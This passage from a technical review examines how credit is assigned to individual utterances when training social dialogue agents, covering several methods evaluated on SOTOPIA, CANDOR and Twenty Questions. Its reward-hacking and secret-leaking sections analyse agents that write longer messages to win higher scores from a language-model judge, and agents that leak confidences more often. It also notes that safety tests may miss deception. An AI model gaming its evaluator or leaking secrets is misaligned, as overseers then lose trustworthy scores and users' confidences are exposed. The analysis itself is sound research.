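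With contribution weights, no later reward cancels an earlier one in this way. A compliment rated 3 in a sale that scored 8 receives a reward of 8, and nothing is subtracted afterwards. *PGPO* (2026) describes the crucial restriction as using the potentials of successive states instead of an arbitrary bonus for an action. A contribution weight is an arbitrary bonus of this kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that language models design for other tasks, and warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes.

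The guarantee covers which policies are best, but not how quickly an agent finds them. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. The guarantee also doesn't protect against errors in the final score.

More importantly, it applies only if training adds up the rewards until the end of the conversation, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that γ must match the discount used in that sum. Yu and colleagues train each reply on its own reward alone, which amounts to a discount of zero, so γ must also be 0. The extra reward is then just −Φ(s), which is the same for all sixteen candidates, so GRPO subtracts it out. Shaping in this strict sense therefore has no effect on their training. To benefit from it, they would have to continue the conversations.

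### What human raters preferred

In the results so far, language models or programs scored the agents. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* used human raters instead. The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with rewards based on how o3-mini divided survey answers among utterances. Then 300 crowd workers read conversation excerpts with possible next replies from several models and chose the best replies on nine criteria.

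On excerpts from the CANDOR video calls, the trained models generally did somewhat better than the original Llama. The interestingness score rose from 9 to 18 out of 100 when o3-mini had only the text, and to 22 when it also had descriptions of the listener's face and voice. For whether raters would talk to the model again, the corresponding scores were 16, 20 and 21. An older method that used hand-designed rules for facial expressions scored 23.

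The text-only version transferred poorly to SODA, a collection of short artificial dialogues. It scored below the original Llama on four of the six social criteria, while the version with face and voice beat Llama on all six. In emotional support conversations, raters found both versions much more positive but less sensible. The score for sensibleness fell from 92 to 83 for the text-only version and to 77 for the version with face and voice. Rewards based on how good the listener felt may have taught the models to favor warmth over content.

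The researchers trained each model only once, for lack of computing power. The margins of error they publish describe the variation between parts of the test set, so they can't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking. They also trained no Llama on random or equal divisions of the survey answers, which leaves open how much o3-mini's judgment contributed. (The raters' choices are a little strange in any case. On the social criteria they mostly preferred the original Llama to the replies people had actually given in the calls, perhaps because many of those were as short as "Yeah".)

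### Longer messages and leaked secrets

In SOTOPIA, Yu and colleagues' best agent talks far more than the imitating agent. Its messages average 77 words instead of 37, and its conversations last 19.6 messages instead of 14.4. Since an episode ends after 20 messages, almost every conversation runs to the limit. If the agent writes half of the messages, it produces about 750 words per conversation, compared with 270 for the imitating agent. Training on the goal alone raised the average message length only to 52 words, but made conversations nearly as long.

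Yu and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because agents trained with reinforcement learning sometimes end up giving short, formulaic replies. In one of their examples, a character expresses sympathy, offers to stay close to the fire and asks to share a blanket, all in one message. Such a message can earn credit on all three dimensions, so a reward that combines them plausibly favours long messages.

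The ratings may also explain why conversations no longer end early. A goodbye is likely to get a low rating, since it rarely advances the goal and the rules allow at most a 1 once the goal is met. Almost any other remark might get a higher one. This would favour continuing the conversation over leaving, even though the training never adds up rewards over a conversation.

Longer messages may be more persuasive, or they may only get higher scores from the judge. A language model that looks for evidence of effort towards a goal will find more of it in 750 words than in 270. A buyer in a real chat might not read a message that long to the end.

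The agent also became worse at keeping secrets. Its average score, on a scale from −10 to 0, fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set of scenarios. That could mean a serious leak in about one conversation in sixteen, or smaller slips in more of them. Agents trained on goal, relationship or knowledge alone did not get worse in this way. The score was lower still, at −1.31, when the combination counted the goal double.

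An agent that says more has more opportunities to reveal a secret, and sharing a confidence is a common way to build a relationship. None of the three rewards penalizes this. The exact figures may be unreliable, because GPT-4's scores for secrets agreed poorly with human ratings in the original SOTOPIA study. But the direction of the change is unsurprising when training rewards three other dimensions and ignores secret-keeping.

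Yu and colleagues also ran general safety tests. Their agent was less likely than the imitating agent to continue a text in a toxic way (50% against 78% under ordinary instructions), and the two did equally well on questions of common-sense morality. These tests don't check whether the agent lies, which is the obvious risk in a negotiation. The attributing model was told to ignore an utterance's quality. The mark for social rules hardly changed, from −0.06 to −0.08, but a lie that the judge can't recognise from the transcript doesn't lower this mark. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation and deception.

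### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without getting better at the intended task. Yu and colleagues argue that their agent does not do this, because its improvement doesn't depend on a particular judge or partner.

Five different language models, acting as judges, scored the agent between 0.86 and 1.49 points above the imitating agent. This rules out a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but the agent could still be using one that works on language models generally, such as writing longer messages.

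The results with different partners are less uniform:

| Partner | Imitation only | Direct, goal only | Direct, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating agent | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The agent trained on three dimensions beats imitation with every partner, though only by 0.17 with Claude. The agent trained on goal weights alone falls below imitation with two of the five partners. This matters for judging the weights because only the goal weights are meant to measure contributions to the goal score. Their benefit seems to depend on the partner, while adding relationship and knowledge produced the more robust gains.

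Yu and colleagues also point out that their agent scores higher than GPT-4o (7.17 against 6.97), the model that supplied both the conversations and the ratings. They conclude that the agent learned more than it could have by imitation. That is probably true, but GPT-4o was also the judge, and an agent trained for thousands of steps on GPT-4o's ratings might well get higher scores from it than GPT-4o does when it simply plays a character.

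Human raters are the best check on this. They scored 28 conversations for each agent without knowing how it had been trained. The best agent scored 5.89, compared with 5.41 for SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method that trains an agent on its own most successful conversations. This gain of 0.48 is half the 0.97 measured with GPT-4o as the rater. The benefit of adding relationship and knowledge to the goal shrank from 0.60 with GPT-4o to 0.09 with human raters. These differences are imprecise because so few conversations were scored. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2, a difference between two agents has a standard error of about 0.5.

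The agents trained on contribution weights are probably better at these scenarios, but by less than the headline scores suggest. It is less clear whether they improved because the weights are right, since the agents also changed in other ways, above all by talking more. A simple test would be to instruct the imitating agent to write about 75 words per message and to keep going until the limit. If its goal score rose to around 7.5 without any reinforcement learning, most of the improvement would have little to do with which utterances got the credit.

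## Credit from changes in predicted success

Instead of rating the utterances once the conversation has ended, one can forecast the episode score at every point along the way and credit each turn with the change:

credit of a turn = forecast after the turn − forecast before it

The last forecast is the score itself, since nothing is left to predict. Suppose the forecast in the dresser sale is 2 at the start, still 2 after the buyer answers the opening question, 4 after the exchange about free delivery, and 8 at the end. The three turns get credits of 0, 2 and 4.

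These credits add up to 6, the final score minus the first forecast. This holds for any conversation, because the forecasts in between cancel out:

(2 − 2) + (4 − 2) + (8 − 4) = 8 − 2

Adding a forecast after the agent speaks and before the partner replies separates the agent's contribution from the partner's. If that forecast is 6 after the seller names $180, the last rise of 4 splits into 2 for naming the price and 2 for the buyer's acceptance.

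The earlier account of the partner's share divided the sale in the same way, but it used the true expected scores, which nobody has in practice. A forecaster's numbers can differ from them:

| Point in the sale | Forecast | Credit | True expected score | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | – | 4 | – |
| After the opening question and answer | 2 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| After the offer of free delivery and the reply | 4 | 2 | 6 | +1 |
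| After the price and the acceptance | 8 | 4 | 8 | +2 |

This forecaster's initial prediction was too low, so it assigns a total of 6 points instead of 4. It also gave no credit to the opening question.

Such errors can't change which policy is best if training rewards each utterance with the sum of its own credit and all later credits. Forecast differences are then equal to the final score plus potential-based shaping, with the forecast as the potential. In the dresser sale, the shaping rewards would be 0, +2 and −4, and adding the final score of 8 turns the last one into +4. Several of the methods below don't have this guarantee because they reward each utterance only for its own credit.

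### Older versions

Before the idea was applied to conversations, *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) used it for video games in which points arrive long after the moves that earned them. RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict the final score at every step of a finished game. Each step is credited with the difference between two consecutive predictions. A correction at the end accounts for any remaining prediction error, so the credits always add up to the real score. In Bowling, for example, the credit moved to the actions that steered the ball. A standard algorithm learned faster with RUDDER in 32 of 52 Atari games and faster without it in the other 20.

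Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that prediction errors create spurious rewards. If nothing important happens in a turn but the forecast drifts from 4 to 5, the turn still gets one point of credit. Subtracting one forecast from another increases the error. When two forecasts have independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their difference is √2 (about 1.4) times as large. Suppose each forecast is typically off by 1 point and an utterance truly raises the expected score by 0.5. The difference then has the wrong sign 36% of the time.

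However, errors shared by two neighbouring forecasts cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other. If a forecaster overrates every friendly buyer by 2 points, it does so both before and after the offer of delivery, so the difference is unaffected. When the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has the wrong sign only 21% of the time, and any correlation above 0.5 makes the difference more accurate than a single forecast. This is one reason to choose an LSTM, whose consecutive predictions rely on the same memory.

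Return decomposition leaves out the forecasts. ("Return" is the usual term for the total reward of an episode.) It trains a model to give every step a reward such that the rewards add up to the episode's score, by minimising

(G − sum of the predicted rewards)²

Adding up a reward for every step takes a lot of computation in long episodes. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) therefore estimates the total from a random sample of the steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) places this method between full decomposition and giving every step the same reward, because it gives up some accuracy to be simpler.

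Lee and colleagues tried these methods on the survey answers from the CANDOR video calls. RUDDER predicted a conversation's total with a mean squared error of 286, worse than the 245 from always guessing the average answer. Half an hour of small talk evidently contains few events from which a small model can predict how someone will fill in a survey. Randomized return decomposition reduced the error to 172, but it gave nearly the same reward to every utterance, which can get the total about right when most answers are similar.

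The paper's own method, GELI, trains the reward model to match the survey answer and also to predict 1 for an utterance if the listener's face showed a positive emotion in response, and 0 otherwise. GELI uses facial expressions only in training, and the finished reward model reads text alone. The error of the total rose slightly, to 177, while the variance of the rewards more than tripled. Utterances that drew a positive expression scored 0.063 higher than the rest, compared with 0.007 for decomposition alone.

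The difference showed up in the trained agents. Raters compared several versions of Llama 2 and marked those they would talk to again:

| Training of Llama 2 | Would talk to again |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Return decomposition only | 11% |
| Listener's face only | 26% |
| GELI (both) | 42% |

So the decomposition that best matched the survey answers produced the worst agent. Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, but the gap between 11% and 42% is large enough to take seriously.

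### Rating progress before and after a reply

A large language model can supply the estimates of success without any training. Wang and colleagues, a mostly Alibaba-based team, built LHRL-VGR for SOTOPIA. Its agent first writes a short strategy and then a reply that carries it out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates from 0 to 10 how far the agent has achieved its goal, just before and just after the reply. The second rating comes before the partner answers, so a lucky acceptance can't inflate the credit.

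The method then rescales the difference. A rise counts as a share of the points still to be gained, a fall as a share of the points that could be lost, and the result runs from 0 to 1:

reward = (1 + rise ÷ (10 − rating before)) ÷ 2

reward = (1 − fall ÷ rating before) ÷ 2

A rise from 2 to 4 gives 0.63, a rise from 8 to 10 gives 1, and no change gives 0.5. The sum of the rewards over a conversation is no longer meaningful, but the training never uses it, because it only compares eight replies at the same point in the conversation. All eight share the rating from before the reply, so subtracting it doesn't change their order.

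Those comparisons are noisy. To measure the noise, Wang and colleagues took SOTOPIA dialogues of 1 to 20 turns and made eight versions of each that differed only in a space, a punctuation mark or a single word. They had the judge score all eight and calculated the variance of the scores. They then did the same with eight different replies to each dialogue.

| Variance of the eight scores | Nearly identical dialogues | Different replies |
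|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 44.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Above 0.6 | 0% | 34.6% |

(The paper reports 50 dialogues, but the percentages fit 81.) For nearly identical dialogues, the variance averages roughly 0.3, so a single score is typically off by nearly 0.6 points. Comparing two replies again means subtracting one noisy score from another, so the comparison is off by about 0.8. In about two thirds of the cases, the scores for eight different replies varied no more than scores can vary when only a comma changes.

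LHRL-VGR therefore uses the progress reward only when the variance of the eight replies' scores is above 0.3. Otherwise, it rewards the replies for how well they follow the agent's strategy. Without this gate, GRPO would magnify small random differences. Because the judge gives whole numbers, eight scores within a point of one another can't have a variance above 0.3, so such replies never get the progress reward.

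The threshold also lets a good deal of noise through. At least a third of the nearly identical dialogues had a variance above it, so a group of equally good replies will often get the progress reward and train the policy on random differences. A higher threshold would keep out more noise, but the goal score fell steadily as Wang and colleagues raised the threshold, presumably because it also filtered out real differences.

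With GPT-4o as the partner, the full method reached a goal score of 7.65 on the hard scenarios, compared with 7.11 for imitation and 7.23 for training both stages on progress alone. In separate tests that removed one component at a time, the full method scored 7.63, compared with 7.21 without the progress reward and 7.50 without the strategy-following reward that the gate switches to. The 0.13 difference from removing the strategy-following reward is too small to rule out chance, so the noise measurements are better evidence for the gate than the training results.

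The judge is prompted to rate how well the characters have achieved their goals so far, so these ratings are not strictly forecasts. An offer of free delivery has achieved nothing until the buyer reacts, so on a literal reading of the prompt it should not raise the rating. LHRL-VGR does use a forecast to reward the strategy. The judge predicts how the conversation would continue under each of eight strategies and scores the expected outcome. Leaving out this forecast lowered the goal score to 7.20, about as much as leaving out the progress ratings.

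### Learning the forecast from outcomes

ITPO, the method whose attributing-model baseline barely improved on undivided outcomes, needs no judge for individual utterances. Its developers, Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Meta, start with two copies of the language model. One stays frozen, and the other learns from the outcomes of finished conversations. For each token that the agent wrote, they compare the probabilities under the two copies:

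value of a token = β × log(probability under the trained copy ÷ probability under the frozen copy)

The constant β sets the scale. Adding up the values of all the tokens in an utterance gives e, the evidence for that utterance's contribution. Adding up e over all the agent's utterances gives a total E for the conversation, which the formula σ(E) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−E)) converts into a predicted outcome between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the trained copy to make this loss small, with G on a scale from 0 to 1:

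loss = −G × log σ(E) − (1 − G) × log(1 − σ(E))

The running total works as a forecast of success, and e is the change in that forecast. For example, if β = 1 and the trained copy assigns the offer of free delivery twice the probability that the frozen copy does, then e = log 2, or about 0.69. If the running total was 0 before the offer, the predicted chance of success rises from 50% to 67%. If the trained copy assigns a demand for $320 half the probability that the frozen copy does, then e is −0.69 and the running total falls by 0.69.

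The training data doesn't label which utterances mattered, so the trained copy has to learn this from differences between conversations. If offers of free delivery are common in successful sales and rare in failed ones, making them more probable brings the totals closer to the outcomes. But the offers may only have accompanied success without causing it. Luck is a further problem, because the total has to match the outcome but contains no entry for the partner. The effect of a surprisingly generous reply can only show up in the evidence for the agent's next utterance, which may not have contributed to the outcome.

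The values of single tokens are erratic. In one tutoring conversation, the values of words such as "with" and "please" rose and fell sharply during training, while the summed value of the tutor's first reply ranked highest from the twentieth step onwards. PRIME, an older method, uses the same values token by token. With RLOO, PRIME scored 55.90 on the medical task and ITPO scored 63.49.

Even the sums have an unstable scale, so the same conversation can get larger rewards at one stage of training than at another. The normalised version fixes this by using the softmax formula given earlier to turn the evidence into shares of G. But these shares can't be negative. Suppose the seller demands $320 (e = −2), apologises (e = 1) and offers delivery (e = 2), and the sale scores 6. With η = 1, the rewards are 0.08, 1.59 and 4.33, so the demand gets a small positive reward even though the evidence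 showed that it did damage.

The normalised version nevertheless gave the better results in most of the tests. Wang and colleagues report that, with RLOO, it beat the undivided outcome by 34.4% in tutoring, 12.0% in writing and 8.0% in medicine. These percentages refer to scores that include the penalty for length:

| Task, with RLOO | Undivided outcome: result | Undivided outcome: score | Normalised ITPO: result | Normalised ITPO: score |
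|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.06 | 21.82 | 32.50 | 29.33 |
| Writing | 37.35 | 35.34 | 44.83 | 39.59 |
| Medicine | 65.12 | 61.22 | 69.24 | 66.14 |

The tutor's answers became 3.4 percentage points more accurate, a much smaller gain than 34% suggests. More than half of the improvement in its score came from writing less than half as many tokens. On writing tasks, quality clearly improved, but the agent also wrote more, which reduced the gain in its score.

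Normalised ITPO also scored higher than the attributing model's shares in all six comparisons with RLOO and GRPO, by 4.4 points on average. This is the best evidence so far that a forecast learned from outcomes can work better than shares assigned by a language model, though that model was fairly small and was not updated during training. ITPO also had the advantage of tasks with checkable results. In a negotiation scored by another language model, the trained copy would learn to predict that model's scores, including its mistakes.

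### The probability of a known answer

When an agent is trying to find out something the developers already know, they can measure its progress by the probability it assigns to the right answer.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, did this with the game Twenty Questions. Their method is called Delta-Belief-RL. After every question and answer, they read off the probability b that the policy itself assigns to the secret word, and credit the turn with the change in its logarithm:

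credit = log(b after the turn) − log(b before the turn)

If the secret word is "violin" and its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004 when the agent learns that the object is a musical instrument, the credit is log 4, or about 1.4. This takes one extra calculation with the model already being trained, so it doesn't require a judge or a second model.

The full reward for a question combines a tenth of this credit, the result of the game, and penalties for repetition, bad format and length. Training collapsed when the researchers multiplied the credit by 0.5 or more. They also set all negative credits to zero, because large falls in probability made training unstable. As a result, the credits may no longer add up to the overall change in log probability. If the probability of "violin" goes from 0.001 to 0.004, down to 0.002 and back to 0.004, the full credits add up to 1.4, but the positive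 ones alone add up to 2.1. An agent could in principle earn more by letting the probability fall and then raising it again, although the result of the game and the penalties discourage this.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters found the word in 24.8% of games, compared with 16.5% when trained with one reward for the whole game. A model with 4 billion parameters found it in 33.7%, compared with 24.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger, found it in 14.4% without special training. The habit of asking useful questions also carried over to other tasks. In simulated customer service, where the agent has to find out what is broken, the two models did 5 and 11 percentage points better than those trained with one reward per game.

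A rise in the probability of the correct answer differs from a rise in the chance of success, and Zhang warns against treating information gain and causal contribution as the same kind of credit. Suppose a seller asks how the buyer plans to pay, and the buyer mentions a large bonus. The forecast of a sale goes up, but the question only revealed money the buyer already had. With another buyer, the same question might have revealed an empty bank account and lowered the forecast. If the forecasts are accurate, these changes average out to zero unless the seller can use the information. In contrast, an informative question raises the probability of the correct answer on average. Twenty Questions is right to reward that increase, because the agent needs only information to succeed.

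*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the answer more cautiously. Its agents answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. For every turn, the method calculates the change in the average log probability of the reference answer's tokens. It then goes back to just before each of the turns with the largest falls and tries alternatives. It favours alternatives that make the answer more probable and continues the selected one to the end. The original path stays in the data, so the result is a tree of conversations with shared beginnings.

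The credit comes from the final results, which the method passes back from the ends of the branches. Where a path divides, the earlier turns get a weighted average of the branches' results. Promising branches get less weight, to correct for the method's preference for selecting them. For example, suppose one branch halved the probability of the answer and failed (−1), and another doubled it and succeeded (+1). Their weights are in the ratio of 2 to 0.5, so the turns before the division get 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. The method uses the forecast to choose where to search and how to weight the results, but a turn gets no credit merely for making the answer look more probable.

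In one comparison on questions that need several searches, the model answered 51.8% correctly when training revisited the turns with the largest falls in predicted success, compared with 49.0% for random turns. Revisiting turns where the model had been uncertain gave 51.2%, so most of the gain didn't require knowing the answer. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Another method, IGPO, uses the change in the answer's probability directly as a reward. It averaged 43.6% across seven sets of questions, while TreeHCA averaged 44.9%.

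Most social conversations have no such answer. The probability of a sentence like "It's a deal" is an imperfect substitute, because a buyer may instead say "I'll take it" or ask where to send the money. Auzina and colleagues see a similar problem in any task with several good solutions, where rewarding the probability of one may make the agent's output less varied. The probability of a future acceptance is also only a forecast of the partner's behaviour, so it brings back the uncertainty that a known answer was supposed to remove.

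### Utterances that prepare a later success

The opening question in the dresser sale got no credit because the forecast stayed at 2. The seller learned from the answer that the buyer had no car, which made the offer of free delivery possible, but the forecast didn't account for that. When the seller made the offer, the forecast rose, and the offer got credit for the question's contribution as well as its own.

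If the forecast doesn't rise when an utterance lays the groundwork for later success, that utterance gets too little credit. Because the credits have a fixed total, the missing credit goes to a later utterance, when the benefit becomes obvious. For example, a question about budget that gets a cool answer may even lower the forecast, and the later proposal to pay in instalments then gets too much credit. An agent trained on these credits learns to propose instalments but not to ask about the budget to find out when to propose them.

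A model that assigns credit after reading the full transcript can avoid this mistake, but a forecaster can't see later utterances. The same limitation may explain why the weights that Yu and colleagues obtained without hindsight helped so little in training.

Training can correct part of the error by giving each utterance some of the credit that comes after it. Generalized advantage estimation, which Wang and colleagues use in one version of ITPO, multiplies the next credit by a factor λ between 0 and 1, the one after that by λ², and so on. For the dresser sale, with credits of 0, 2 and 4:

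| λ | Opening question | Free delivery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

With λ = 0, each utterance's credit depends entirely on the forecaster's judgment at that moment. With λ = 1, an utterance gets the final score minus the forecast made just before it. Over many conversations, this credits utterances that lay groundwork for later success, but it brings back the noise of giving every utterance the whole score. A value in between leaves some error from the forecaster's misjudgments and some from noise. The better the forecaster is at recognising a useful question when the agent asks it, the lower λ can be.

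## Credit from rerunning the conversation with utterances removed

Forecasts follow a conversation in order, so an utterance whose benefit comes later, like the opening question in the dresser sale, can get no credit. Another approach is to remove utterances, let the conversation continue without them, and measure how far the score falls.

Let v(S) be the average episode score when the seller has made only the utterances in the set S and then carries on as usual. Three utterances can be kept or removed in eight ways. (Some of these values are newly invented and don't match the earlier examples.)

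| Utterances kept | v |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| u1 (asks what the buyer needs) | 2 |
| u2 (offers free delivery) | 3 |
| u3 (names $180) | 4 |
| u1 and u2 | 4 |
| u1 and u3 | 5 |
| u2 and u3 | 7 |
| All three | 8 |

Without any of the three, the seller would have scored 2, so together they added 6 points.

### Removing one utterance at a time

Leave-one-out credit is the loss from removing a single utterance and keeping the rest:

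credit of an utterance = v(all) − v(all except that utterance)

The opening question gets 8 − 7 = 1, the offer of free delivery 8 − 5 = 3, and the price 8 − 4 = 4. These credits add up to 8, which equals the episode score only by coincidence. The utterances together added 6 points. Leave-one-out assigns 2 points too many because some of the gain depends on several utterances being present, and each of them gets credit for it.

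The method takes fairly little compute, since a conversation with ten utterances needs only ten altered versions. But a rerun also lets the speaker make every later decision again. Suppose the seller makes a harmless remark about the weather and later makes the mistake of demanding $320. In a rerun from the remark, the seller may not make that demand, so the remark seems to have caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this by attributing the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome, which here would be the demand.

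### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. For a conversation, start with no utterances and add them one at a time, crediting each with the rise in v when it joins. Because the credits depend on the order of joining, the Shapley value averages them over every possible order:

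| Order of joining | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, u2, u3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| u1, u3, u2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| u2, u1, u3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| u2, u3, u1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| u3, u1, u2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| u3, u2, u1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **2.17** | **3.17** |

The averages add up to 6, the value added. The credits in the first row, 0, 2 and 4, match the changes in the forecast, because those changes are measured only in the order in which the seller spoke. The other orders give the opening question some credit.

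The same average can be written as a sum over sets of utterances. For utterance i in a conversation with n utterances by the agent,

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of utterances in S, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the utterances in S come before i. For the offer of free delivery, the factor is ⅓ when it is added to an empty conversation, ⅙ when it is added to either of the other two utterances alone, and ⅓ when it is added to both. Its credit is therefore ⅓ × 1 + ⅙ × 2 + ⅙ × 3 + ⅓ × 3 ≈ 2.17.

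The attraction of the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two utterances that add the same to every set get the same credit.
- **Null player:** an utterance that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two marks, dividing each mark separately and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing the sum.

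*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies the Shapley value to groups of cooperating language models and bases its claim to fairness on the first three of these properties. Leave-one-out credit has all of them except efficiency.

### How SAVOIR computes its rewards

SAVOIR, a method by Feng and colleagues, applies the Shapley value to the SOTOPIA conversations that Yu and colleagues published. It replaces the attributing model with simulation.

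For each conversation with n utterances to test, the program always includes the empty set, the full set, each utterance alone, and each set missing just one utterance. It then draws more sets, mostly very small or very large ones, up to a total of 12n + 2 or 200, whichever is lower. For every set, it rebuilds the conversation from the chosen utterances and the partner's original replies to them.

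Two language models complete each rebuilt conversation twice. A judge scores each result on SOTOPIA's dimensions, with weights of 0.5 for the goal, 0.3 for the relationship and 0.2 for knowledge. The average of the two scores is v(S).

Next, a technique called KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from the tested sets. It looks for the credits that make this total as small as possible:

sum over the tested sets of w(S) × [v(S) − v(none) − the credits of the utterances in S]²

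w(S) = (n − 1) ÷ [number of sets of the same size × |S| × (n − |S|)]

The weights are largest for very small and very large sets. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full sets, so in practice the credits must match those two values exactly. (The paper's formula omits v(none), so it holds only if an empty conversation is worth 0.) With all eight sets of the dresser sale, this calculation gives the same credits as averaging over the six orders: 0.67, 2.17 and 3.17.

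The program then rescales the credits within each conversation to run from 0 to 10. A reward model learns to predict the rescaled credits, and GRPO trains the policy on those predictions, much as in Yu and colleagues' work.

### What the simulations cost

Yu and colleagues ask a language model to read each transcript once per dimension, or three requests per character. SAVOIR needs up to 400 simulated dialogues per conversation, each with its own judgment. For a character with ten utterances, about the maximum in SOTOPIA, the formula gives 122 sets and 244 dialogues.

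Feng and colleagues report lower figures for 16 utterances, 98 sets and about 196 dialogues, but their formula gives 194 and 388. They report that computing the credits for 7,500 conversations takes 20 hours on two processors. Even with the lower count, that would mean simulating about 20 complete dialogues per second. Elsewhere they describe the 7,500 as annotated utterances, which would need far fewer simulations and fits the 20 hours better. Either way, the credits are computed only once, before the policy's own training, which takes another 56 hours.

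Sampling is unnecessary for short conversations. A conversation with six utterances has only 64 possible sets, while the formula gives a sample size of 74, so testing every set would take less computation.

Two simulations per set also leave a lot of noise. If the score of a simulated dialogue has a standard deviation of 2, the average of two is typically off by 1.4. In the dresser sale, a Shapley value computed from all the sets would be off by about 0.9, which is more than the opening question's credit of 0.67. Leave-one-out credit would be about as precise with the same number of simulated dialogues.

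### Replies to things nobody said

Feng and colleagues call their method principled, in contrast to the heuristic judgments of an attributing model. The Shapley value is mathematically sound, but the credits can only be as good as v, and the rebuilt conversations are a weak basis for v.

When SAVOIR removes an utterance, it also removes the partner's reply to it but leaves the other replies unchanged. If it keeps only the price of $180, for example, the rebuilt conversation consists of that price and the buyer's acceptance. The buyer originally accepted after hearing about free delivery, but now accepts without having heard about it, and the simulation starts with the dresser already sold.

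Every set that contains the price would therefore score about 8. If the other values stay the same, the Shapley values change considerably:

| Utterance | Buyer reacts to what was kept | Original acceptance stays |
|---|---|---|
| u1: asks what the buyer needs | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| u2: offers free delivery | 2.17 | 0.67 |
| u3: names $180 | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Both columns add up to 6 and satisfy all four axioms. But the second column shifts most of the credit from the utterances that made the acceptance possible to the one that happened to come just before it. A careless reader of the transcript might show the same bias.

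The paper's worked example shows the problem. Mia wants to finish a video game, and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia says that she needs to win (a1), promises to help afterwards (a2), offers to finish in five minutes and write an outline (a3), and closes with "Great, let's get started then" (a4). One of the tested sets leaves out a3, so Mia says "Great" to an agreement that Benjamin never gave. Another set keeps only a3 and scores 7.5, close to the full conversation's 8. The offer may have been that good, but Benjamin's agreeable reply to it probably raised the score.

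A better version would keep the agent's chosen utterances but have the simulated partner write new replies, so a buyer could refuse the seller's price. This would require generating more messages, and some utterances would still sound odd, such as a price "including the delivery I mentioned" when the seller hadn't mentioned delivery.

### Fair division of a doubtful score

The Shapley axioms ensure that v is divided fairly among the utterances, but they don't correct errors in v itself. In SAVOIR, v depends on how one language model plays the partner, how another plays the agent, and how a judge scores the result. If the judge favors long messages, the utterances' credit will reflect that bias. If the simulated customers seldom walk away, as Chen found for a sales agent, pushy utterances get too much credit.

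With no utterances kept, the simulated agent holds a new conversation in its own way, so v(none) is its ordinary score in that scenario. The credits therefore measure improvement over that score. This is sensible for training, but the same utterance earns less credit when a better agent runs the simulations.

It is also doubtful whether training needs the credits to add up to the score, the property (called efficiency) that sets the Shapley value apart from leave-one-out. GRPO, as used here, never adds up the credits. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the scheme that forced the rewards to add up to the score did worse than the one that didn't.

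### Rescaling from 0 to 10

SAVOIR gives up efficiency in any case when it rescales the credits. The lowest credit in a conversation becomes 0, the highest becomes 10, and the others keep their relative distances. This is what happens to Mia's four utterances:

| Utterance | Shapley value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| a1: says that she needs to win | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| a2: promises to help afterwards | 0.8 | 4.17 |
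| a3: offers five minutes and an outline | 1.5 | 10.00 |
| a4: closes the deal | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| Total | 3.0 | 15.00 |

The Shapley values add up to 3, the difference between the 8 points of the full conversation and the 5 points of the empty one. The rescaled values add up to 15, a number without any meaning. The closing remark helped a little but now gets nothing, and the promise is worth five times as much as the opening instead of twice as much. (The example also lists a weight of 0.33 for sets of one or three utterances. The formula gives 3 ÷ (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, and 0.33 would be right for a conversation with three utterances. The slip is harmless here because all the sets shown with a finite weight get the same one.)

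Rescaling causes bigger problems in bad conversations. Suppose a seller makes three utterances that all lower the expected score, with credits of −0.5, −1 and −3. After rescaling, they get 10, 8 and 0. The first utterance hurt the sale but gets the highest possible reward because the others hurt it more. Shapley values can represent harm, which ratings from 0 to 3 can't, but rescaling removes that information.

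The scores also lose all information about how well the conversation went. In SAVOIR, the best utterance of a conversation gets 10 whether the conversation succeeded or failed. Yu and colleagues keep this information by multiplying their ratings by G. Dividing every credit in the dataset by the same constant would have kept the numbers manageable without any of these effects.

### Goal scores with and without Shapley values

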